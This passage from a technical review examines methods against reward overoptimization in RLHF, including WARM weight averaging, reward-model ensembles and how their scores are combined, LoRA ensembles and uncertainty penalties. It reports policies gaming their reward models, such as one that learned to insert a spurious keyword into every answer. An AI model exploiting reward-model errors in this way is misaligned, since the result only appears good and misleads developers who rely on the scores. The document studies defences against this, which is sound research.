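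2. Freeze it, attach a scoring layer, and train only that layer on preference pairs. Machine learning researchers call this linear probing.
3. Make M copies, and train all the layers of each copy with the Bradley-Terry loss. Give each copy the data in a different order and use slightly different settings.
4. Average the M final values of every parameter.

The second step gives every copy in WARM the same trained scoring layer to start from. This avoids the damage that a scoring layer with random weights does to useful features in the first updates, a problem Yang and colleagues also tried to solve.

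The third step must produce different models, because averaging identical ones changes nothing. Ramé and colleagues drew the learning rate from 1 × 10⁻⁵, 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 1 × 10⁻⁴, and the dropout rate from 5% and 10%. They also tried starting the copies from different points in the imitation stage (after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps), a variant they named Baklava. A developer who already tries several learning rates to find the best one has most of the necessary models and would otherwise discard all but one.

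### Why averaging the weights works

It is surprising that averaging the weights of two neural networks works at all. Suppose two tiny reward models, A and B, each have two internal units. In model A, unit 1 detects politeness and unit 2 detects factual errors, and the score is unit 1 minus unit 2. In model B, the units have swapped roles, and the score is unit 2 minus unit 1. Both models give any particular answer the same score. In their average, each unit responds to a blend of politeness and errors. Each unit's output weight is the average of +1 and −1, which is zero, so the averaged model gives every answer a score of zero.

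Networks trained from different random weights have this problem across a great many units, because nothing determines which unit learns which role. Starting both models from the same pretrained network largely prevents it, because each unit already has a role and fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to give it another.

Researchers call the resulting property linear mode connectivity. For two models with weights φ₁ and φ₂, it holds if every mixture is at least as accurate as the same mixture of the two accuracies:

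accuracy of [(1 − λ) φ₁ + λ φ₂] ≥ (1 − λ) × accuracy of φ₁ + λ × accuracy of φ₂, for all λ from 0 to 1

Ramé and colleagues recount earlier work on image classifiers, which found that averaging weights works when the networks share pretraining but fails when they are trained from scratch, even if they start from the same random weights.

They checked the property for reward models that score summaries of Reddit posts. The training summaries came from versions of GPT-3, while the test used 92,000 pairs of summaries from Google's PaLM models, some only pretrained and others optimized with RLHF. Mixtures of two reward models had the property. The gain was larger when the two runs differed more, but it was still small, with all accuracies between about 75.8% and 76.5%.

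A developer can run the same check with little compute by averaging the weights of two models and testing the averaged model. If its accuracy is lower than the mean accuracy of the two, the runs have diverged too far for weight averaging to work.

Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) represents each weight update as the product of two thin matrices. Averaging these matrices separately across models and then multiplying the averages can give a different result from averaging the products. For example, if both matrices are the number 1 in one model and −1 in the other, each model's product is 1, but the averaged matrices are both 0. The developer should therefore multiply the matrices within each model first, then average the products.

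### How it differs from averaging scores

An ensemble, the older way to combine reward models, runs every model on each answer and, in the simplest version, averages their scores. When two models' weights are close together, the score changes almost linearly along the line between them, so averaging the weights gives nearly the same result as averaging the scores. Both methods then cancel some of the random error of individual runs.

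Ramé and colleagues noticed that weight averaging did slightly better on unfamiliar data. Their simplified explanation assumes that each run learns a given feature, such as "the summary names the main event", with probability p. If a run learns the feature, its lower layers extract it and its scoring layer gives it a weight. The extracted feature and its weight are both 1 if the run learned the feature and 0 if it did not.

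In an ensemble, each run multiplies the strength with which its lower layers extract the feature by the weight its scoring layer gives it. The product is 1 × 1 in runs that learned the feature and 0 × 0 in the others, so the feature's average influence over many runs is p, the probability that a run learns it. With weight averaging, both quantities are averaged across runs before they are multiplied. Each average is p, so the feature's influence is p².

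A feature that 90% of runs learn therefore has an influence of 0.9 in an ensemble and 0.81 in a weight average. For a feature that 20% of runs learn, the figures are 0.2 and 0.04. The common feature outweighs the rare one by 4.5 to 1 in the ensemble and by about 20 to 1 in the weight average. If the rare features mostly help a run memorize particular pairs, the weight-averaged model should memorize less than the ensemble.

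The result of p² is a limit for infinitely many models. With M models, the expected influence in this simplified setting is p² + p(1 − p)/M, so the effect is weaker for the numbers of models that people actually train:

| Models averaged | Influence at p = 0.9 | Influence at p = 0.2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.855 | 0.12 | 7.1 |
| 6 | 0.825 | 0.067 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 0.819 | 0.056 | 14.6 |
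| No limit | 0.81 | 0.04 | 20.3 |

The argument assumes that features do not overlap, that each run learns a feature completely or not at all, that runs are independent, and that the scoring layer has unlimited, nearly noiseless training data. It also assumes a two-layer network. Ramé and colleagues suggest that with L layers, p² would become pᴸ, which for a large model would eliminate any feature that even a few runs missed. Real weight averages behave much more like ensembles than this predicts, so the argument explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

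Along with the quirks, weight averaging suppresses correct features that few runs learn, such as checking a summary's dates against the original post when only two runs in ten learn to do so.

Weight averaging gives a shortcut that every run learns more influence relative to sounder features that only some runs learn. The shortcut's p is 1, so it keeps its full influence while the other features lose some of theirs. Its advantage over a sound feature with p = 0.7 is 1.4 to 1 in an ensemble and 2 to 1 in a weight average. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if each model relies mainly on length, WARM probably will too. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built preference data in which the better answers tended to contain an irrelevant keyword. A policy trained against a WARM model learned from this data ended up using the keyword in every answer.

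### Training with a quarter of the labels reversed

To test the explanation, Ramé and colleagues reversed 25% of the training labels, trained pairs of reward models, and combined each pair by averaging either their weights or their scores. On training pairs with reversed labels, the weight average matched the wrong label less often than the score average did, by up to about six percentage points. It was slightly worse on training pairs with correct labels, equal or slightly better on held-out pairs, and better on the 92,000 unfamiliar pairs. One would expect these results if weight averaging removes some memorization.

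Weight averaging removes only some of the memorization of reversed labels. The models and their combinations agreed with between a third and a little over half of these labels. A model that had ignored them and was right about 77% of the time would have agreed with only about 23% of them. Each run lasted 10,000 steps of 128 pairs, or 1.28 million pairs, on a dataset of 123,000 posts, so the models probably saw each pair several times and had many chances to memorize its label.

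The reversed labels also lowered accuracy on unfamiliar pairs from about 76% to about 71%. In the main example, averaging two models recovered less than one of those five percentage points, so weight averaging is a poor substitute for better labels.

### Results in best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

The gains in accuracy are small, but training a policy against a reward model tends to exploit the model's mistakes, so removing a few of them can matter more than the change in accuracy suggests. Ramé and colleagues measured the quality of summaries that were either chosen by the reward model or written by a policy trained with it. They used a control reward, which is the score from a larger reward model that was right on 80.1% of the unfamiliar pairs, and preference labels from PaLM-L, a large language model that had also labeled the training data.

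The best-of-n experiments used up to 8 summaries per post from a PaLM policy and up to 1,000 from a policy based on T5, an older Google model. By the control reward, WARM with two models chose better summaries than either of the two best single models or an ensemble of the same two, and WARM with six models did better still. PaLM-L preferred WARM's choices to randomly chosen summaries in up to 92.5% of cases. WARM also did better in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, where the control model labeled the training data.

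Averaging also makes it less important which single model a developer picks from a batch, a choice that is easy to get wrong. The single model that ranked the unfamiliar pairs most accurately was worse at choosing among the T5 summaries than the second most accurate model.

The reinforcement learning experiments used a version of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO, with a KL penalty. With a single reward model, the control reward rose and then collapsed. With WARM, it reached a higher peak and collapsed later. WARM also did better at equal KL divergence, so the gain does not come merely from smaller scores slowing the policy down. The best KL coefficient was lower for WARM than for a single model, since the policy could move further before it began to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

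The best policy trained against a six-model weight average, reached after 3,500 steps, won 99.8% of comparisons with the starting policy and 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained for 3,000 steps against the best single reward model. The second result is a large difference, given that scoring an answer with the averaged model takes no more compute than with a single model.

However, PaLM-L both labeled the training data and judged the results, so the 79.4% shows that WARM is better at learning PaLM-L's preferences. People might prefer the same summaries, but the experiments didn't test this. All the experiments were on summaries, which are short and have a narrow range of acceptable answers. The ensembles in the policy experiments had only two members because larger ones took too much compute to run. WARM beat them in a fair comparison, when it also used two models, but six-model WARM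 wasn't compared with an ensemble of six.

WARM also gives up two advantages of an ensemble. It cannot combine models with different architectures or pretraining, and it gives only one score per answer. An ensemble gives several scores, and large differences between them are a sign that the combined score may be unreliable.

### How many models to average

Ramé and colleagues trained ten reward models, ranked them by accuracy on the unfamiliar pairs and added them to the average from best to worst. This worked better than adding them in random order or from worst to best. Averaging all ten delayed the collapse in reinforcement learning longer than averaging six but didn't raise the peak, perhaps because the last four models were less accurate.

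The reward models were ranked on response pairs written by models of the same family as the policy. This did not bias the comparison, since the best single model was chosen in the same way, but a developer without such data would have to use ordinary held-out pairs, which may be a worse guide. Dropping only the runs that have clearly failed and averaging the rest is safer than searching through many combinations on a small validation set.

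### Later tests of WARM

Two 2025 studies tested WARM as a baseline for their own methods, mainly on chatbot answers, though one also included summaries.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, averaged five reward models based on Gemma2-2B and trained with slightly different learning rates and random seeds. They trained each policy with PPO for one epoch. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared each policy's answers with those of the starting policy. The win rates below correct for answer length.

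| Method | Win rate against starting policy | Average length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| One ordinary reward model | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| One reward model with an ℓ2 penalty | 0.0% | 1,868 | 1.45 |
| WARM, five models | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Scores rescaled by their running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Scores passed through a sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

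WARM turned a complete collapse into a modest improvement, which is strong evidence that it helps outside summarization. But two methods that only transform the scores of one reward model did better, while WARM needed five models. The best was the researchers' own method, which takes the sigmoid of the difference between an answer's score and a reference answer's score.

The table exaggerates the differences because it reports the final checkpoint of policies that all trained for the same time with a weak KL penalty. In the same setup, a stronger penalty improved the win rate of an ordinary reward model. Fu, Zhao and colleagues note that their method did little for the best checkpoint of a run and mainly made the choice of checkpoint matter less. The same may be true of WARM here.

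*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) provides a less direct comparison on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Its method penalizes changes in a statistic of the policy's last layer. GPT-4 compared answers from this method with answers from several alternatives, including a six-model WARM and a five-model ensemble. Each entry gives the percentage of wins, ties and losses for the paper's method, so fewer wins mean a stronger alternative.

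| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts | AlpacaFarm prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, no KL penalty | 76 / 17 / 7 | 78 / 12 / 10 | 68 / 20 / 12 |
| One reward model, KL penalty | 59 / 30 / 11 | 46 / 33 / 21 | 51 / 29 / 20 |
| Ensemble, average score | 64 / 27 / 9 | 66 / 23 / 11 | 57 / 27 / 16 |
| WARM | 56 / 33 / 11 | 57 / 28 / 15 | 53 / 28 / 19 |

WARM did better than the average-score ensemble on all three sets of prompts, and about as well as ensembles that combined their scores more cautiously. But an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty did about as well as WARM on two of the sets and better on the harmlessness set. The policies were never compared directly with each other, so small differences mean little. A developer should still tune the KL penalty before doing five extra training runs, and then test whether adding weight averaging helps further.

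### Averaging checkpoints from one run

Averaging several checkpoints from the same run needs no extra training. Ramé and colleagues tried this with checkpoints saved after 8,000 and 10,000 steps. Averaging them gave lower accuracy on unfamiliar pairs than averaging separate runs, so they used only the last checkpoint of each run in WARM. They explain that early checkpoints are less accurate and late ones are too similar.

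The argument about p and p² supports the same conclusion. If a run has memorized a mislabeled pair by step 8,000, it has probably still memorized it at step 10,000. Both checkpoints then contain the same error, so averaging them does not reduce it. Checkpoint averaging can smooth out random step-to-step changes in the weights, but it does much less to reduce what the run has memorized.

An experiment on images found similarly little benefit. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Fake it till You Make it*, trained a reward model to distinguish a few hundred high-quality images from an image generator's output, then used it to select the generator's best images. They compared a single checkpoint with two ways of combining checkpoints saved at regular intervals. Higher is better for every measure except FID, which measures the distance from real target images.

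| Method | FID | ImageReward | PickScore | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single checkpoint | 14.48 | 0.048 | 19.612 | 0.280 |
| Average of checkpoints | 14.56 | 0.067 | 19.624 | 0.280 |
| Vote among checkpoints | 14.61 | 0.063 | 19.618 | 0.281 |

Averaging checkpoints slightly improved two measures of human preference and slightly worsened FID. Elsewhere in the paper, using the reward model to pick the best of ten images raised PickScore by 0.19, about sixteen times the gain from averaging checkpoints. The results have no error estimates, so the differences may be noise. Liu, Zhan and colleagues also don't specify whether they averaged the checkpoints' weights or their scores, and their reward model did not learn from preference pairs, so the experiment provides little evidence about language models.

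Averaging late checkpoints is still worth trying when the budget covers only one run, because it costs almost nothing. Comparing the result with the final checkpoint on unfamiliar data will show whether it helped, though the difference is likely to be small at best.

### Upcycling and merging

A newer method creates the variety within a single training run. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) temporarily turns the reward model into a mixture of experts, a network with several alternative versions of some layers. This conversion, called upcycling, copies each feed-forward layer (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately) into eight identical experts. One shared expert processes every token and contributes 75% of the layer's output. A small router picks two, four or six of the other seven experts for each token, and these supply the remaining 25%.

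After training on preference pairs, Fu and Xue merge the experts back into one ordinary layer:

merged weights = 0.75 × shared expert + w₁ × expert 1 + … + w₇ × expert 7

where w₁ to w₇ add up to 0.25. The experts all began as copies of the same layer, so averaging them is possible for the same reason as in WARM. The merged model has the size and speed of an ordinary reward model.

The weights w start out equal, at about 3.6% each, and the method then tunes them on 1,000 preference pairs. The tuning probably changes them very little, because it lasts at most 200 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. In that time, an optimizer such as Adam can move each underlying parameter by only about 0.02, which changes the weights by a few percent of their value. The merge is therefore close to a fixed average dominated by the shared expert.

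Fu and Xue trained policies with PPO and a KL penalty, and measured their quality with a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model. With an ordinary reward model based on the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, the gold score rose early and then collapsed. With the merged model, it peaked higher and then declined, but ended well above where it did with the ordinary model. When the merged model had four or six active experts, the gold score was also generally higher than with a three-model WARM or ensembles of four models.

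Training the merged model took about two hours, compared with one hour for an ordinary reward model and four for the ensemble. The merged model scored a batch of answers in 382 milliseconds, the same as an ordinary model, while the ensemble took 1,544.

The quality of the policies' answers improved less clearly. GPT-4.1 nano preferred the answers from the six-expert version in 36.4% of cases and those from an ordinary reward model in 21.3%. Against the average-score ensemble, the six-expert version won 22.0% of cases and lost 17.6%, but the four-expert version lost to that ensemble. Fu and Xue report no such comparison with WARM.

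The ordinary reward models were also suspiciously weak. One based on Pythia, with 1.4 billion parameters, ranked only 48.0% of held-out harmlessness pairs and 44.6% of helpfulness pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. The merged version reached 55.2% and 54.8%. Fu and Xue trained for three epochs at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the learning rate multiplied by the number of epochs was 9 × 10⁻⁵. In the sweep by Malik and colleagues, accuracy peaked when this product was about 6 × 10⁻⁶ and was already poor at 6 × 10⁻⁵. Small models often tolerate higher learning rates, but the baselines may still have been badly overtrained, which would make a method that reduces overfitting look better than it is.

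The policy's protection may not come from merging itself. With six active experts, the unmerged mixture's gold score kept rising for most of training, while the merged model's peaked higher and then fell. In that case, merging mainly improved speed. Results also depended on how much the shared expert contributed to the output. At 10%, the policy exploited the reward model late in training. The final gold score was highest at 50% and lowest at 90%.

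All of this evidence comes from the researchers who developed the method, and their policies used reward models of at most 1.5 billion parameters. For now, WARM is the better-tested way to get a single averaged model, and upcycling is mainly of interest to a developer who has enough compute for about two training runs but not five.

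## Combining the scores of an ensemble

Running an ensemble takes more compute than running one weight-averaged model, but a developer can choose how cautiously to combine the members' separate scores.

### Building the ensemble

Developers usually build an ensemble by fine-tuning one pretrained model several times on the same preference data, changing only the random seed. The seed determines the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training pairs. Training each member on a different part of the data would make the members vary more, but each would be less accurate. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, gave every member the full dataset for that reason. Separately pretrained members vary more, but few developers can afford to pretrain several models.

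Changing only the random seed can change a reward model's scores substantially. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with the same data and settings, and the models gave widely different scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman. Some of this spread is harmless because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero.

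For this reason the scores need a common scale before anyone combines them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, standardize each member separately:

standardized score = (raw score − member's average score) / member's typical spread

Standardizing each member's scores, by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread, prevents a member whose scores run from −20 to 20 from outweighing four members whose scores run from −2 to 2. The average and spread are computed on a set of responses not used for training, optimization or final testing. Training every member with a penalty on the sum of the scores it gives to each pair of compared responses also helps keep the members' zero points close.

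Even after standardizing over a whole dataset, a member's scores can be too low or too high on a particular prompt. Suppose one of five members scores every answer to a prompt 4 points too low. The mean of the five falls by 0.8 for every answer, so the ranking stays the same. But the minimum will usually be that member's score, regardless of the other four. A developer who uses the minimum can avoid this by sampling several responses to each prompt from the starting policy and subtracting each member's average score on them from its scores for that prompt.

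### Four ways to combine the scores

The mean adds up the members' scores and divides by their number. The median is the middle score, and the minimum is the lowest. The fourth rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

combined score = mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose five reward models score two responses to the same prompt. Response A gets 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0. Response B gets 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0 and 8.0, perhaps because it contains a phrase that the fifth model has wrongly learned to score highly.

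| Rule | Response A | Response B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.4 | B |
| Median | 2.0 | 1.0 | A |
| Minimum | 1.9 | 0.8 | A |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 2.00 | −1.53 | A |

One faulty model is enough to give B the higher mean score, although the other four all score A higher. The median goes wrong only if at least three of the five make a similar mistake. It suits this kind of error, but none of the experiments below reports results for it. With the minimum, a bad response gets a high combined score only if all five models overrate it, but a low score from any one model is enough to make the combined score low.

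The variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so keeping the same rankings requires halving λ. A penalty on the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) avoids this problem. In the example, the choice of λ hardly matters because any value above about 0.05 selects A.

The minimum also gives a more pessimistic estimate as the ensemble grows. If the members' scores for a response follow a normal distribution, the lowest of three scores is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of five is 1.16 below and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below.

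### One formula behind three of the rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single formula. They imagine an adversary who may shift weight toward the members with the lowest scores, but who pays a price, β times the KL divergence, for moving away from equal weights. The worst the adversary can do is

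combined score = −β × log(average of e^(−score/β) over the members)

When β is very large, shifting weight is penalized so heavily that the weights stay equal and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, which gives the minimum. For values in between, the formula is exactly the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) if the scores are normally distributed.

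The full formula and the variance penalty can give very different results when the scores are far from normal, as they are for response B. With β = 1, which corresponds to λ = 0.5, the full formula gives B a score of 1.21, between the lowest member and the mean. The variance penalty gives −1.53, well below any member's score. Hahami and colleagues point out that no reweighting of the members could justify such a value. The ranking of A and B is unaffected, but in reinforcement learning the size of the score also matters, and a few extreme penalties could dominate an update.

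Hahami and colleagues suggest using the coefficient of the policy's KL penalty as β, so that λ needs no tuning. This looks impractical, because a KL coefficient of 0.01 would give λ = 50, a hundred times the value that worked best in the experiments by Coste and colleagues. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes, and their paper contains no experiments to support linking them.

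They also calculate that a small ensemble gives a poor estimate of how much its members disagree. With five members and normally distributed scores, the estimated variance has a typical error of 71%. Reducing this to 10% would take about 200 members. The penalty on a single response is therefore very noisy, although the errors partly average out over the many thousands of responses in a training run.

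### The experiments by Coste and colleagues

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of ensembles against overoptimization in language models. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences as the gold model. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy generated two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled which was better. In half of the experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

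They trained five proxy reward models for five epochs each, with different seeds. Most experiments used proxies with 44 million parameters, and others used proxies with 7 million or 1.3 billion. For best-of-n sampling, they drew up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score. They also trained policies with PPO for 3,000 steps.

In best-of-n sampling with the 44-million-parameter proxies, all three rules tested (mean, minimum and variance penalty) raised the final gold score above the average for single models. The gain was about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones, though the abstract gives a maximum of 70%. With noisy labels, using the mean still led to overoptimization, but using the minimum or the variance penalty did not.

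These percentages are hard to interpret, because the gold model's scores have no natural zero either. Win rates are a better guide. With noisy labels, the responses chosen by the ensembles beat those chosen by a single model on about 58% of prompts according to the gold model, and the three rules were within half a point of each other. The results for other sizes of reward model, also with noisy labels, show where the rule made a difference:

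| Proxy size | Optimization | Mean: win rate over a single model | Variance penalty: win rate over a single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The variance penalty added only 1.5 to 4 points in best-of-n sampling but about 7 or 8 under PPO. This makes sense because PPO can keep adjusting the policy to exploit one member that scores its outputs too highly, whereas best-of-n can only pick from the starting policy's samples. Consistent with this, disagreement among the members grew about 2.5-fold with noisy labels when PPO optimized the mean score, but only about 20% with a variance penalty of 0.1.

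Conservative rules still needed a KL penalty. Without one, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization under PPO but did not stop it. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, they stopped it without noticeably reducing quality, and a longer run of 10,000 steps remained stable. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to do the same, which restricted the policy so much that its final gold score was clearly lower. For a developer, this twentyfold difference is probably the most useful result in the paper, because it lets the policy move further from its starting point before quality falls.

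Ensembles of four members did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and a fifth member added little. Most reasonable values of λ worked. Validation loss did not predict which single models would overoptimize. In one set of five, the model with the highest loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. A developer who trains one model therefore cannot tell from its loss whether its random seed produced a model that will overoptimize.

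The single models may have been easy to beat. Their amount of training, measured as learning rate times epochs, was about eight times what worked best in the sweep by Malik and colleagues, and an ensemble has less to correct when its members stop earlier. The labels were also reversed at random, whereas human mistakes are less evenly spread and could mislead all five members at once.

### Cheaper ensembles

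Five full reward models take five times the memory of one, and during PPO they have to fit alongside the policy and its supporting models. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2024) compares full copies with two designs that share most of their weights. In the first, a single network has several scoring layers, or heads. In the second, each member has its own head and set of low-rank (LoRA) weights, called an adapter.

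The size of an ensemble of k members is given below, where M is the number of parameters in the network, L is the number in a head and A is the number in an adapter. The example assumes five members based on a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Design | Parameters | Example | Passes through the network per response | What differs between members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copies | k(M + L) | 35 billion | 5 | All the weights |
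| Several heads | M + kL | 7.0 billion | 1 | The last layer |
| Adapters | M + kL + kA | about 7.1 billion | 5 | The last layer and a small adjustment to the others |

Adapters save memory but little scoring time, because each one changes the network's internal representations, so the network has to process the response once per adapter. Using several heads on one network saves both memory and time, because the network processes the response only once.

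#### Several heads on one model

*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared an ensemble of three reward heads on a shared 1.3-billion-parameter model with an ensemble of three full models of the same size. Both ensembles used the minimum of their three scores, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model served as the gold standard. Over 15 epochs of PPO and three seeds, the policy trained against a single reward model overoptimized, and its gold score fell. The policies trained against the two ensembles avoided most of that decline, and both reached similar gold scores. The shared model needed one epoch of training, compared with three for each full model.

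This is encouraging, but the full ensemble was not at its best. Ahmed and colleagues limited it to three members because they understood earlier work to show no benefit from more, but Coste and colleagues had found a clear improvement from three to four. The comparison is also less clean because the shared model trained for fewer epochs and so had less time to memorize its data.

There is good reason to doubt that heads on a shared network can disagree usefully. They all use the same features, so if those features don't capture factual errors, no head can detect them. With the features fixed, training a head is logistic regression, which moves every head toward the same solution regardless of where it started. Ahmed and colleagues mention an earlier study of summaries in which disagreement among such heads was only weakly related to errors. They suggest that their more open-ended prompts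 may explain why the approach worked better for them.

#### Low-rank adapters

Zhang and colleagues trained three-member ensembles on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and averaged the members' scores. In best-of-n sampling with up to 200 responses, adapters did as well as full copies, and both did better than several heads. In PPO, adapters had the highest win rates. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers to two-part questions out of 10, the PPO policies scored 4.35 ± 0.12 with adapters and 4.20 ± 0.10 with several heads, a difference that could be chance. The researchers also report 4.16 for full copies, but they say they couldn't fit full copies into memory during PPO, so it is unclear what that figure measures.

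Adapters did poorly on a pretrained model that had never learned to predict rewards, so Zhang and colleagues first trained the whole network with several heads on one preference dataset, then trained the adapters on a second dataset of human preferences. The other ensembles trained on both datasets without splitting them into stages, so finishing on human data may explain part of the adapters' advantage. The members of the adapter ensemble share everything the network learned in the first stage, including its mistakes.

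Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary adapters were too alike to give a useful measure of uncertainty. Disagreement rose quickly early in policy training and then failed to distinguish good responses from overoptimized ones. Their remedy adds a term to the training loss that pushes the adapters apart. It stacks one weight matrix from each adapter into a larger matrix and rewards a high value of

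nuclear norm / Frobenius norm

The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and the Frobenius norm measures the overall size of its entries. If two adapters were each a single row of length 1, the ratio of the nuclear norm to the Frobenius norm would be 1 for identical rows and 1.41 for rows at right angles. With this term, disagreement rose gradually as the policy moved away from its starting point, which makes disagreement a better warning signal.

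On a dataset of helpful dialogue, an ensemble of five ordinary adapters ranked 71.0% of test pairs correctly and an ensemble of five diversified adapters ranked 72.0% correctly, compared with 68.5% for one fully trained model. On summaries, all three were within 0.3 percentage points. Making the adapters' weights more different does not guarantee that their scores will differ where it matters, because quite different weights can produce nearly the same scores.

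### What caution costs

Ensemble members can disagree because a response exploits one faulty member, or because the response is good in a way that some members have not learned to recognize. Suppose response C is a correct proof by an unusual method, and the five models score it 6.0, 5.5, 1.0, 5.0 and 1.5. Its mean is 3.8 and its median is 5.0, so selecting by either would favor C over response A, the ordinary answer from the earlier example. Its minimum is 1.0 and its variance-penalized score is 1.57, so selecting by either of these more conservative rules would favor A.

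In best-of-n sampling, this loses one good response. In reinforcement learning, the loss can build up. The policy gets little reward for unusual responses, so it writes fewer of them and has less chance to improve on them. Zhai and colleagues saw signs of this when they subtracted a penalty based on the standard deviation. The gold score on summaries stopped falling late in training, whereas using the mean score with the same diversified adapters had led to overoptimization. But the reward model's own score was lower with the penalty. They suggest that the penalty discouraged exploration of unfamiliar responses, both good and bad, and they list excessive caution about good responses close to the training data as a limitation.

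No rule that uses only the members' scores can reliably separate B from C. A developer can instead collect the responses whose scores have a high mean and a high variance, have people label them, and add them to the training data. If the members scored a response too high, the new labels correct them, and if the high scores were right, the penalty on similar responses shrinks. Hahami and colleagues mention a faster alternative, which is to have a stronger language model judge the uncertain cases.

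### Uncertainty penalties in 2025 and 2026

Banerjee and colleagues use disagreement between reward models to restrain the policy instead of lowering the score. Their version of PPO multiplies the KL penalty on each response by the variance of its scores, so the policy can move freely toward responses on which the reward models agree but incurs a large penalty for moving toward those on which they disagree.

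The experiment compared 80 policies trained with this method to 80 trained with ordinary PPO. All were based on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and scored by the ten reward models described earlier. A larger reward model measured their true quality. Average quality was about the same, 0.34 with the new method and 0.31 without it, but the variance between policies fell from 0.076 to 0.012, and the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting model fell from 29% to 5%.

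For a developer who can do only one training run, a lower risk of a bad result is valuable even if the average does not improve. But the comparison is not quite fair, because multiplying the KL penalty by the variance also changes its average strength, and a stronger penalty would by itself make the policies more alike. Comparing the method with ordinary PPO tuned to the same KL divergence would show how much of the benefit comes from penalizing responses differently. As expected, the method also helped less in simulations where the variance was similar for all responses.

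A developer can also estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. The reward model in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) predicts a distribution for each response, with a mean and a standard deviation. During policy training, the method keeps a list of recent distributions, computes the uncertainty of each new response relative to that list, and subtracts a multiple of it from the reward. This takes only one model, but it relies on that model's own estimate of its uncertainty, whereas an ensemble can reveal one member's confident mistake when the other members give different scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports that discounting uncertain rewards reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%, but in grid worlds and simulated robots, not language models.

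The most direct recent comparison of aggregation rules found almost no difference between them. In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 attempted solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems. At least one attempt was correct for 44 of the problems. Averaging the models' scores selected a correct solution for 12 of those 44, while taking the minimum, penalizing uncertainty, and weighting the models based on their correlated errors each did so for 13. The best single model did so for 9. The ensemble's advantage over the five single models averaged 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

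A difference of one problem is too small to show which rule is better, and the small model that wrote the solutions got only 3% of its attempts right. But the result agrees with the best-of-n experiments by Coste and colleagues, and with the finding by Zhang and colleagues that the mean did about as well as the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The mean is a sensible default for best-of-n sampling with a moderate number of responses. The case for a conservative rule is stronger in long reinforcement learning runs, especially with noisy labels.

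### The claim that conservative training backfires

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, June 2026) reports that conservative offline training makes later reward hacking worse. "Conservative" here describes how the policy is trained, not how an ensemble's scores are combined, so the finding is not direct evidence against the minimum or the variance penalty.

They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO, using three values of β, the coefficient that keeps the policy close to its starting model. They then trained each policy on school mathematics problems with reinforcement learning. The reward was the plain mean of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, and the share of correct answers served as the true reward. Their measure of damage rose with β, from 31.1 at β = 0.31 to 43.0 at β = 1.0 and 145.8 at β = 2.38.

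The evidence for a trend is weak. Sahoo and colleagues report no repeated runs, and three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order one time in six. A rank correlation over three points therefore cannot reach the significance level of 0.05 that they report. The second-stage KL penalty also grew stronger as β increased, so the three runs differed in more than their starting policies.

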